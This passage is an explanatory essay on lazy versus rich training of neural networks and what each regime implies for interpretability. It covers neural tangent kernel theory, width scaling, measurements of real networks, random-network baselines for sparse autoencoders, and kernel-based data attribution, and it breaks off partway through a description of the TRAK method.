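# Lazy and rich training of neural networks: what they imply for interpretability and alignment

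## What lazy and rich training are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Both lazy and rich training can fit the examples perfectly. In lazy training, each weight changes so little that the network's inner workings stay almost exactly as they were at the start, but together these small changes produce the required change in output. In rich training, also called feature learning, the inner workings change to suit the task.

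The distinction comes from mathematical work on very wide networks, mostly from 2018 to 2020. It matters for AI safety because much safety research makes assumptions about what training builds inside a network. Interpretability researchers try to work out a network's computation from its internals, which requires training to have put something there to find. People who worry about AI systems with unintended goals usually assume that training formed an internal goal. And people who train a model further to make it safer want to know whether that training restructures anything inside the model or only shifts its outputs slightly.

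We write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on an input x, such as a photograph or a passage of text. The network computes this output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers computed between the input and the output are called hidden activations. A feature is a property of the input that these activations represent, usually as a direction in the space of activations. For example, a language model might have a direction along which French text scores high and English text scores low. A circuit is a set of connected components that computes something identifiable from features.

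Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs miss the targets. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. With infinitely small steps, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow, which is easier to analyse. Large models are usually trained at least twice. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a huge general dataset; fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset or reward. Laziness is relative to a starting point, so pretraining could be rich and fine-tuning lazy. Whether fine-tuning a language model is lazy in practice is an empirical question.

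### The linearized network and its kernel

Take a network at its starting weights w₀ and approximate it to first order in the weights:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(x; w₀) lists, for each weight, the rate at which the output on x changes with that weight. This approximation, called the linearized network, is linear in the weights but can be as nonlinear in x as the original network, because ∇f(x; w₀) depends on x in a complicated way. The functions it can express as w varies make up the tangent space.

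Any smooth model stays close to its linearization for the first few steps of training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) coined the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the model stays close to its linearization until training stops.

What a training step does to the output follows from the same approximation. Suppose the network takes one step on a single example x′ with target y′, under the squared loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². The weights move by

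Δw = −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′; w)

and the output on some other input x moves by roughly ∇f(x; w) · Δw, which is

Δf(x) ≈ −η K(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). It is the inner product of the two gradients, and it measures how far a step on x′ moves the output on x. If K(x, x′) is zero, training on x′ doesn't change the output on x. If it is large and positive, correcting an underestimate at x′ also raises the output at x. For a finite network at given weights, K is called the empirical NTK. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to an infinitesimal weight update. It adds that when the matrix of K's values on the training set is positive definite, any pattern of training errors can be corrected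 by some change to the weights.

The one-step rule holds in both regimes, provided the step is small. The difference lies in K. In rich training K changes as the weights move, so the influence of one example on another at the end of training may look nothing like their influence at the start. In lazy training K stays what it was at w₀, and then the whole of training has a closed solution. Under squared loss, with zero output at the start and training run to convergence, the network ends at

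f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training examples and the coefficients cᵢ are the ones that make f fit every target (this needs the kernel matrix to be invertible). Statisticians know this as kernel regression. They were using it long before deep learning, with kernels that they chose by hand. If the initial output is not zero, Jacot and colleagues show that one extra term appears: the initial function minus the kernel's own interpolation of that function's values on the training points.

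Under lazy training, a network's behaviour on new inputs depends on its starting weights, its architecture and the training data, and the data enter only through the coefficients. The kernel, which measures similarity between inputs, is fixed before training begins and determines the order of learning. The error along each of the kernel's directions decays at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, so errors along the strongest directions decay fastest. On a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a first eigenvalue of 0.0457 and a second of 0.00108, so the first component, which is almost a constant function, decays about forty times as fast as the second. How efficiently lazy training learns a given task therefore depends on kernel-target alignment, which is how well the kernel's strongest directions match the function to be learned.

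### A network with two weights

The following model is about the smallest that shows both regimes. It has one numerical input, two weights u and v, and an output scale A, a fixed multiplier on the output:

f(x) = A(uv − 1)x

Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at zero for every x. To learn the line y = x, training has to bring the slope A(uv − 1) to 1, which means uv has to reach 1 + 1/A.

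The gradient of f has two entries, Avx for the weight u and Aux for the weight v. Under gradient flow u² and v² always grow at the same rate, so weights that start equal stay equal, and both end at √(1 + 1/A). The kernel is

K(x, x′) = A²(u² + v²)xx′

which starts at 2A²xx′ and ends at 2A²(1 + 1/A)xx′. Over training it grows by the factor 1 + 1/A.

The linearized version of the model is A(u + v − 2)x, and its weights both end at 1 + 1/(2A). Putting these weights into the actual network gives a slope of 1 + 1/(4A) instead of 1.

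| | A = 100 | A = 1 | A = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value of u and v | 1.005 | 1.41 | 3.32 |
| Growth of the kernel | 1% | 2-fold | 11-fold |
| Final weights of the linearized network | 1.005 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Slope of the actual network at those weights | 1.0025 | 1.25 | 3.5 |

With A = 100, the weights move by half a per cent and the linearization is nearly exact, but with A = 0.1, the weights more than triple and the linearization is useless for predicting them. The linearization works when A is large because a large multiplier on the output means that a tiny change in the weights is enough to produce the required change in output, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a tiny distance.

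The time course of learning also differs. If s is the current slope and the inputs have an average square of 1, gradient flow gives ds/dt = 2A(A + s)(1 − s). For large A, the factor A + s hardly changes, so the error decays exponentially at a nearly constant rate, as in any linear model. For A = 0.1, the error's decay rate starts low and rises 11-fold as the weights grow, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight.

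Both regimes end at y = x in this example because only one slope fits the data. Large networks have far more weights than examples, so many functions fit, and the regime affects which of them training finds. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analysed this for a family of simple linear networks. According to the summary of this line of work in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020), training implicitly minimizes a sum of squares at the lazy end and a sum of absolute values at the rich end. The first favours spreading a prediction thinly over many inputs, and the second favours relying on a few.

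### Output scale and initialization

Chizat and colleagues turned the intuition about the output scale into a general criterion. For squared loss, training is lazy when the following quantity is much smaller than 1:

κ = (distance from initial output to target) × (second derivative of the model) / (first derivative)²

with the derivatives taken in the weights, at the start, and measured by their size. Multiplying the output by A multiplies the second derivative by A and the squared first derivative by A², so κ falls like 1/A as long as the initial output stays bounded. In the two-weight model κ is 1/(2A): 0.005 at A = 100 and 5 at A = 0.1. The criterion is sufficient, not necessary; training can be lazy even where κ is large. Their theorem covers any smooth model with zero initial output. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount of order 1/A, and the outputs of the actual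 and the linearized model differ by an amount of the same order. Nothing in it requires the model to be a neural network, or to have more weights than examples.

Increasing the size of the initial weights has a similar effect to increasing the output scale. If u and v start at τ instead of 1, and we subtract τ² so that the output still starts at zero, the kernel grows by the factor 1 + 1/(Aτ²). Doubling the initial weights therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the output scale. For a network of q layers with ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying all the initial weights by λ is equivalent to multiplying the output scale by λ to the power q. Large initial weights make training lazy and small ones make it rich, again provided the initial output stays bounded.

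*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this in a small network by reproducing an experiment by Chizat and colleagues. A student network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a teacher network with three. The two runs use the same architecture and task but different output multipliers. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow a great deal and gather in the directions of the teacher's three neurons, so inspecting them would show what the teacher computes. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move from their random starting positions.

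### Width

Very wide networks are lazy under some scalings and not under others, as the two-weight model shows. We can add up the outputs of n copies of it, each with its own u and v, all starting at 1. The sum has to be scaled down as n grows, and the two natural factors are 1/√n and 1/n. With 1/√n, the copies together behave exactly like a single model with A = √n. At n = 10,000, A is 100 and the kernel grows by 1% during training. As n goes to infinity, training becomes perfectly lazy. With 1/n, the copies behave like a single model with A = 1, and the kernel doubles during training, whatever the width.

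The same arithmetic applies to real networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the output is a sum of n neurons' activations, each multiplied by 1/√n. To change the output by a fixed amount, each activation needs to shift by only about 1/√n, if all the shifts push the output in the desired direction. If the multiplier is 1/n instead, each activation has to shift by an amount that does not shrink as n grows.

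Jacot and colleagues studied networks of any depth under the 1/√n scaling. The kernel is random in a finite network, but they proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, it converges to a fixed formula that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and then stays constant throughout training. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity and gradient flow over a bounded time. In their experiment with networks of depth 4, the kernel visibly grew over 200 training steps at width 500 and stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. They noted that the hidden layers still take part in the learning, because the change in each activation shrinks to zero as width grows, but the changes together have a substantial effect on the output.

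The main reason to use 1/√n is that it keeps the random initial signals at a sensible size as they pass through a deep network, because a sum of n independent random terms has a typical size of √n. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers first studied infinitely wide networks at initialization, where 1/√n is the right choice, then tried training them and were surprised to find that the hidden representations did not move. Scaling the last layer by 1/n instead restores feature learning. The output then starts at zero in the infinite-width limit, but it can still change by a finite amount at every step. For networks with one hidden layer, this is the mean-field scaling. In experiments by Chizat and colleagues with 100-dimensional inputs and a three-neuron teacher, test error got worse with width under 1/√n but stayed near zero at large widths under 1/n.

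Yang and Hu extended the analysis to deep networks. They considered every scheme in which the multipliers, the initial weights and the learning rate scale as powers of the width n. During training, each activation in the last hidden layer moves by about n^(−r), where a formula gives r for each scheme. They discarded the schemes in which activations or outputs blow up and those in which the function never changes. Under every remaining scheme, the infinitely wide network either learns features (if r is zero) or follows the one-step rule above with a fixed kernel (if r is positive), never both.

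The standard scaling, the default in common software, has r = ½ and falls on the kernel side because outputs blow up unless the learning rate shrinks like 1/n. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal-update scaling to get r = 0 in deep networks. It adjusts the layers separately so that every weight matrix changes as much as it can without a blow-up, and it is now used to carry training settings from small models to large ones. The theorem assumes fully connected networks, a tanh nonlinearity or a smoothed ReLU, and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. It can fail without the condition on the nonlinearity. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer in which only the first layer trains both changes its activations and keeps a fixed kernel.

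Networks trained in practice with the standard scaling do learn features, even though the infinite-width analysis predicts lazy training. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that this is plausibly because practical networks have finite width and take larger steps than the analysis permits. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) argues that training need not be lazy even at infinite width. Language models and most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a loss on predicted probabilities whose gradient with respect to the outputs stays bounded however large the outputs become. With this loss, the learning rate can shrink like 1/√n rather than 1/n as the width n grows. The raw outputs then diverge, but training does not, and the hidden layers still learn features at infinite width. So the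 claim that standard scaling makes wide networks lazy holds for small learning rates, and a modern model's size alone is not evidence that its training was lazy.

### Measuring where a network lies

Yang and Hu's result that training is either lazy or rich applies to infinitely wide networks. At finite width, the output scale can take any value, and training can fall anywhere between the two. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) treats richness as a continuous parameter, with the fixed-kernel regime at zero, and varies it in networks that have to judge whether two symbols are the same. The networks need more training data as richness decreases.

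Researchers mainly use three kinds of measurement to place a real network on this range. They compare the empirical NTK before and after training, check how much the hidden activations have moved, or train the linearized network alongside the real one and compare their performance. Chizat and colleagues used the second and third on VGG-11, a standard image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised the output scale from 1 to 10 million, accuracy dropped and then levelled off. To confirm that the network had become lazy, they measured the share of ReLU neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training, which was 100% in their linearized runs. A widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the linearized regime. For a ResNet, another common design, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

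These gaps somewhat overstate how much worse lazy training performs. The linearized networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training data, which suggests that the problem was too badly conditioned for gradient descent to finish solving. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4% on the test set. Still, the general conclusion has held up. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still listed the lack of feature learning as the main failing of linearized models, and said that it often leads these models to overestimate how much data a task requires.

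The measures do not always agree. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) treats each kernel matrix as one long vector and defines the distance between two kernels as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This distance deliberately ignores overall size. For the two-weight model at A = 0.1, it is zero even though the kernel has grown 11-fold, because the kernel's shape has not changed. The final performance gap between the model and its linearization is also zero. Only the weights, the activations and the speed of learning show that training was rich. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem in larger networks: measures that rely on the initial kernel, the size of the weights or class labels can each indicate rich training where there was none. It proposes a replacement based on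 the tendency of rich training to concentrate on few directions. No measure has become standard, so a claim that a network "is lazy" should specify the measure used.

### What measurements of real networks show

Fort and colleagues still provide the most detailed record of how a kernel changes during ordinary training. They trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tracked its kernel throughout. The kernel changed very fast for the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then continued to change at a low, steady speed. The slowdown also appeared in runs with a constant learning rate, so it was not caused by the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in training.

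To find out when the kernel becomes useful, they trained the full network up to some epoch, linearized it there, and trained only the linearized version from then on. Linearizing at the random starting weights gave poor results, but linearizing after just three or four epochs cut the error by at least a factor of three. By epoch 30 to 90 of a 200-epoch run, the linearized network matched the fully trained one. To separate the effect of large steps from that of nonlinearity, they also ran the comparison with an extremely low learning rate. The full network still beat its linearization when the comparison started in the first few epochs, but not when it started later. So these networks begin with a short rich phase, after which a linear approximation around the weights reached by then works quite well, even though the kernel keeps changing.

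In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Canatar and Pehlevan studied 36 training runs of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the NTK also became more aligned with the target function during training. The similarity structure of the hidden activations aligned with the target too, most strongly in the deepest layers. But high alignment alone did not guarantee high test accuracy. One network had nearly perfect alignment in its last two layers on the training data and only 75.2% accuracy on the test set, compared with 94.7% for the best network.

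Evidence from newer architectures is more limited. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer, an image model built on the same design as today's language models, over 800 epochs. The kernel changes sharply in the first 50 epochs and has settled by about epoch 200. The early change agrees with Fort and colleagues. The later stability does not fully agree, but the measurement covers only ten training points, so I would not put much weight on the difference.

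All of these measurements come from image models. The argument for language models is less direct. Yang and Hu prove that, in the kernel limit, a pretrained network given a new output layer for a later task does no better than one starting from random weights, even if fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. They illustrate this with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word. The vectors for American cities and states remain essentially random in the kernel limit but separate into two groups in the feature-learning limit. Pretraining greatly helps language models such as BERT on later tasks with new output layers, so their pretraining cannot be at the lazy end of the range. The argument excludes only that end, and doesn't show how much a particular model's features changed or when in pretraining they changed most.

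## Whether a lazily trained network contains features to interpret

Lazy training seems to leave interpretability researchers with nothing to study. The argument has three premises:

1. Interpretability works by reading features from hidden activations.
2. Lazy training leaves the hidden activations as they were at random initialization.
3. Random activations hold no features relevant to the task.

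It follows that a lazily trained network holds nothing to read, however well it performs.

The premise about method fits most current practice. Researchers look for directions in activation space that track a concept, train probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) to detect it, and trace which components use those directions. Researchers can also explain a lazy network through its kernel and training data, without reading features, as described in the next section. The other two premises are about networks, and both need qualifying.

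### How far the activations move

For example, a network under the 1/√n scaling might have one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, each with an activation of size about 1. The output is the sum of these activations, each multiplied by a readout weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. At the start of training, the 10,000 products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output has a size of about 1.

Suppose training has to raise the output on some input by 1, and suppose for simplicity that the readout weights stay fixed. Each activation can move by 0.01 in the direction given by the sign of its readout weight. With readout weights of size 0.01, one neuron adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output, and 10,000 neurons add 1. If the shifts had random signs instead, they would change the output by only about 0.01. Gradient descent gives each shift the same sign as its readout weight because the gradient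 of the output with respect to an activation is that activation's readout weight.

Nobody inspecting a single neuron would notice a change from 0.80 to 0.81. In the activation vector as a whole, the visibility of the shift depends on the direction:

| | Length of the vector | Component along a random direction | Component along the readout direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations before training | 100 | about 1 | about 1 |
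| Shift during training | 1 | about 0.01 | 1 |

The shift is 1% of the activation vector's length and is barely detectable along a random direction. Along the readout direction, whose entries are proportional to the readout weights, it is as large as the starting value. The contrast is sharper with a million neurons, because the shift still has length 1 while the activation vector has length 1,000.

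Activations do move in the lazy regime. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) object to the claim that they stay fixed, asking how a network could generalize without extracting any features. In their experiments, the change in each hidden neuron's activation shrank toward zero as the network got wider, but the length of the vector of all these changes did not. They also proved that the correlations between the last-layer activations of different inputs change during training. They conclude that the division into lazy and feature-learning regimes may be too simple.

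The table shows why their finding is compatible with Yang and Hu's theorem that features stay fixed in the kernel limit. A shift of constant length becomes a vanishing fraction of a vector that grows with the network's width. The shift also may not contain the kind of features that interpretability researchers want. In the last hidden layer, the most obvious change is along the direction that the network reads out as its answer. If the network classifies cars, someone who finds a "car" direction there has only rediscovered the output. Explaining how the network recognizes cars would require intermediate features that the output depends on, such as wheels or windscreens.

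### The 2021 exchange about car detectors

In 2021, two participants in an online alignment forum argued about whether lazily trained networks contain features to interpret. One, relying on Yang and Hu's results, claimed in the opening post that networks in the kernel limit cannot learn features. If the neurons' functions never change, a car detector would have to exist at initialization, which is extremely unlikely for a complex function. The same participant added that such networks cannot do transfer learning, meaning they cannot reuse what they learned on one task for another.

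John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, first doubted that the activations stay fixed. The author had sketched the effect of a single gradient step, and Wentworth pointed out that the effect by the time training converges is what matters. The author replied that the result, which goes back to the original paper by Jacot and colleagues, holds for any number of steps, and Wentworth accepted this.

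His remaining objection was about what counts as a feature. Researchers who study circuits often work with combinations of neurons, and a theorem about single neurons doesn't rule out changes in those combinations. He said he would find experiments more convincing than proofs, because it is easy to misread what a proof implies. He wanted someone to apply the methods that work on ordinary networks to the internals of an NTK model, or to test such a model on transfer learning.

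The author answered that adding up many neurons also adds up their starting values, and that this sum is much larger than the change. This is true of random combinations, as the table shows. Wentworth replied that useful combinations would not be random. He expected principal component analysis (PCA) to pick out the combinations that training had changed. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most across inputs. The author then conceded that the change in some combinations does not shrink with width. The author's example weights each neuron by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that neuron, which gives the readout direction in the network above. The author suspected, but did not prove, that combinations of this type account for all of the visible change.

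The arithmetic supports the author's claim about PCA. In the network with 10,000 neurons, the activations have a total variance of order 10,000 across inputs, and the shift from training contributes about 1. Unless the variance is spread almost evenly over thousands of directions, the leading components after training will be those of the random network. Yang and Hu's picture of word vectors for cities and states, which looked random in the kernel limit, was a PCA plot. It comes close to the experiment Wentworth wanted, but Word2Vec is a shallow model, and plotting its word vectors is a much weaker test than analysing circuits.

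On transfer, the author withdrew the claim that it is impossible and said instead that kernel models do the minimal amount of it. The closed solution for lazy training shows how little that is. Suppose a network has learned a function f_old and then trains on a new task with the same fixed kernel. Because f_old is now the initial function, the solution includes the extra term for a non-zero initial output:

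f(x) = g(x) + [f_old(x) − f̂_old(x)]

Here g is the function the kernel would have learned from the new task starting from zero output, and f̂_old is the kernel's interpolation of f_old from its values at the new training inputs. The old task contributes only through the bracketed term, which does not depend on the new labels.

For example, suppose that on some test image the right answer is 1, g gives 0.5 and the bracket is 0.3. The output is 0.8, so the earlier training helped. If the sign of every label in the new task is flipped, the right answer becomes −1 and g gives −0.5, but the bracket is still 0.3. The output is then −0.2, which is further from the right answer than the −0.5 the network would have given without the earlier training. A network with an actual eye detector could attach it to the new output with either sign. In the kernel limit, the earlier training helps only if eyes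 correlate with the output in the same way in both tasks.

Wentworth initially thought that kernel models capture everything important about how networks perform on their original task. He moved moderately towards the post's position after the author described a study that compared ordinary training with the solution given by each network's own initial kernel. The kernel solution was less accurate by 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 13 points on CIFAR and 18 points on part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This supports the claim that feature learning helps on harder tasks. It doesn't show what a circuit analysis of a lazily trained network would find, and neither participant offered one.

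### What a random network can compute

The post's claim about car detectors assumes that a random network contains very little of use. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested how much a random transformer can do. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses an embedding table to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses an unembedding table to turn the result into a prediction. Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding table and the embedding tables, one of which encodes each token's position. They left the layers in between at their random starting values.

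The four tasks were addition modulo 199, recalling which value appeared after a given marker in a list, adding two ten-digit numbers, and checking whether a string of parentheses balances. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts for two-layer transformers with 1,024-dimensional activations.

| Task | Fully trained | Embedding and unembedding trained | Only unembedding trained |
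|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

When the input and output layers were both trained, the random layers between them carried out recognizable algorithms. For modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers around a circle, as they do in fully trained networks. In the recall task, a first-layer attention head linked each value to its marker, and a second-layer head linked the final query to the right value. Researchers had already described this two-step pattern in fully trained models. But the matrices that computed the attention were random, so someone who inspected only those matrices would have found noise. Zhong and Andreas conclude that reading a network's weights without watching how it behaves on data may reveal little about what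 it has learned.

These networks were not lazily trained, though, because their embeddings could move any distance, which changes every activation downstream. The last column tests the premise about random activations more directly, because there the activations stay fixed and training only adjusts how they are combined. On modular addition, this network fitted 47.9% of the training examples but did no better on the test set than guessing among 199 answers. The high score on parentheses isn't strong evidence either, since a simplified transformer whose attention only adds up the preceding tokens reached 97.3%.

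Random layers can compute a lot when their inputs are adapted to them, but with unadapted inputs their activations were of little use for most of these tasks. Lazy training falls somewhere in between. It adjusts all the weights slightly, and these small coordinated shifts add functions that reweighting the last layer cannot produce. For instance, the linearized VGG-11 that Chizat and colleagues trained classified most test photographs correctly, although its pattern of active neurons had not changed.

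Transformers with random middle layers have clear limits, even when their input and output layers are trained. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer transformers of width 128 to memorize arbitrary associations between numbers. The fully trained one stored 80.5% of them, and the one with random layers stored 4.5%. The random-layer network had fewer trainable weights, which explains part of the gap, but it also stored less per trainable weight, 0.4 bits compared with 2.9. On simple children's stories, a random-layer transformer of width 512 wrote mostly grammatical but largely nonsensical text, and it predicted the next token about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. In a third experiment, random-layer transformers were trained to imitate small target transformers of various widths, and the error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32.

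Zhong and Andreas explain both the successes and the failures by arguing that training the embeddings steers the computation into a small subspace where the random layers already do what the task needs. Such a subspace is hard to find unless the computation needs only a few dimensions.

Greater width makes more functions available. In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) argues that an infinitely wide NTK model does not need feature learning because it can select the features it needs from an infinite set of fixed ones. He found that NTK models did worse than finite networks even when he disabled feature learning in the finite ones, and he attributes the poor results at least partly to plain gradient descent. The gap disappeared in his experiments when he used a new infinite-width limit based on an optimizer similar to Adam, the standard choice for large models. His explanation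 has not replaced the usual one, which Simon and colleagues still gave in 2026.

If Sernau is right, lazy networks could match the behaviour of rich ones but might be harder to interpret. A weighted sum over an enormous number of random neurons can detect cars, and so can countless other sums that the network never uses. A probe that detects cars from random activations therefore shows only that the information is available. To show that the network uses it, a researcher would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and check that the output changes as expected.

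### Interpretable output from random networks

Interpretability tools can also produce sensible-looking results on a network that has learned nothing. The most relevant tests use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to reconstruct another network's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is active on only some inputs, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to one feature of the original network. Because a dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, researchers usually get a language model to describe the texts that activate each latent. They then score the description by how well it predicts where the latent is active.

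Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it. One had the model's actual starting weights. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embedding and unembedding tables. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared. For each layer they examined, they trained a separate autoencoder and scored 100 of its latents.

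The control scored close to chance. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. One latent from the middle of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. This latent is easy to describe, but it reflects the word's spelling, not anything the model learned about its meaning.

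Heap and colleagues suggest a simple way this can happen. Language is already sparse, in that any particular word is rare. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of equally few new directions with the same coefficients, so an autoencoder can still recover which words were present. In small experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the random transformers mainly preserve the sparsity of their inputs or increase it.

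The trained and random models did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Sparse autoencoders may therefore find learned features in trained models, but a high average score is not evidence that they have.

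The result also depends on the data. In earlier work that Heap and colleagues cite, sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that words are, so the input data has less structure for a random network to preserve.

The autoencoder can also be partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on ordinary language models but restricted what they could learn. In one version, the dictionary directions were frozen at random values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. For one common autoencoder design, descriptions of the second version's latents scored 0.88 on average, compared with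 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders themselves train lazily, reducing their loss through small adjustments that leave each latent's meaning mostly unchanged from random initialization.

The experiment supports their criticism of the metrics better than it supports this hypothesis. A cosine of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. A unit vector can satisfy the restriction and have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, whereas two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma-2-2B, the main model in these tests, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The movement is far larger than the 1% shift in the example with 10,000 neurons. It also clearly helps. At the same sparsity, a second design explained 85% of the variance in the activations when fully trained, 79% with restricted directions and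 58% with frozen ones.

Neither group trained a language model lazily and then interpreted it, but an autoencoder would probably miss the shift in the 10,000-neuron example. The shift makes up 1% of the activation vector's length and so only about 0.01% of its squared length. Because reconstruction loss measures squared error, using a latent to represent the shift would barely reduce the loss. Korznikov and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

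An autoencoder applied to a lazily trained transformer would therefore probably find much the same latents as one applied before training, with plausible descriptions and good scores. Running the analysis on the starting weights as well would reveal the similarity, and Heap and colleagues advise using such random baselines routinely. Where the starting weights are available, a researcher could also subtract the old activations from the new ones and analyse only the difference, so that the other 99% does not obscure the 1% shift.

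## Explaining a lazy network through its kernel and its training data

A lazily trained network may have no readable circuits, but an exact formula connects each of its predictions to the training examples. The first section stated this formula for a network whose output starts at zero. Deriving it shows what the coefficients mean.

### The prediction as a sum over training examples

Suppose each step of gradient descent uses all the training examples. By the one-step rule, step t changes the output on an input x by

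Δf(x) = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ)

where f_t is the network's function before the step. In lazy training, K is the same at every step, so adding up the steps gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where aᵢ = η Σ_t (yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ))

Here f₀ is the initial function. The coefficient aᵢ is the learning rate times the sum of the errors on example i over all of training, so it is larger when the error takes longer to shrink. Because aᵢ doesn't depend on x, we can interpret the term aᵢK(x, xᵢ) as how far, and in which direction, example i pushed the output on x.

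Suppose there are two training examples with targets 1 and 0. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and the output starts at zero. Fitting both targets requires a₁ + 0.5a₂ = 1 and 0.5a₁ + a₂ = 0, so a₁ = 1.33 and a₂ = −0.67. If a new input has a kernel value of 0.8 with the first example and 0.6 with the second, the first raises its output by 1.07 and the second lowers it by 0.40, giving an output of 0.67.

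Deleting an example has a different effect. Without the second example, a₁ would be 1 and the output would be 0.8. The output would rise by only 0.13, not 0.40, because the deletion also changes the other coefficient. The question "Which data produced this output?" can refer to either quantity, and the methods below differ in which one they estimate.

### Patterns that training learns first

A lazy network can also be explained through patterns across its training data, which are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every training example, and the corresponding eigenfunction extends this pattern to new inputs. Each training step multiplies the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate.

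For the two examples above, the eigenvectors correspond to the average of the two outputs (λ = 1.5) and the difference between them (λ = 0.5). At a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps leave 20% of the error in the average and 60% of the error in the difference, so the network learns the average faster. Fitting the average also requires a smaller change in the weights, because fitting a pattern of unit size requires a squared weight change of 1/λ.

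If a few eigenfunctions make up most of the learned function, listing them gives a much shorter explanation than listing the training examples. But this only helps if someone can work out what the eigenfunctions represent.

### Tracing real predictions with TRAK

As the first section described, the kernel at a real network's random starting weights is usually a poor match for the trained network, so methods for real networks tend to use the kernel after training. By then, rich training may have built learned features into the kernel, so a good result with this kernel isn't evidence that the network trained lazily.

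Simon and colleagues count data attribution, which traces predictions to training data, among the practical uses of deep learning theory. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate what would happen to an output if particular examples were missing from the training set. For a classifier, their method has five steps:

1. Linearize the trained network around its final weights. The network then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, with one entry per weight.
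2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to make it much shorter. This approximately preserves inner products, and therefore the kernel.
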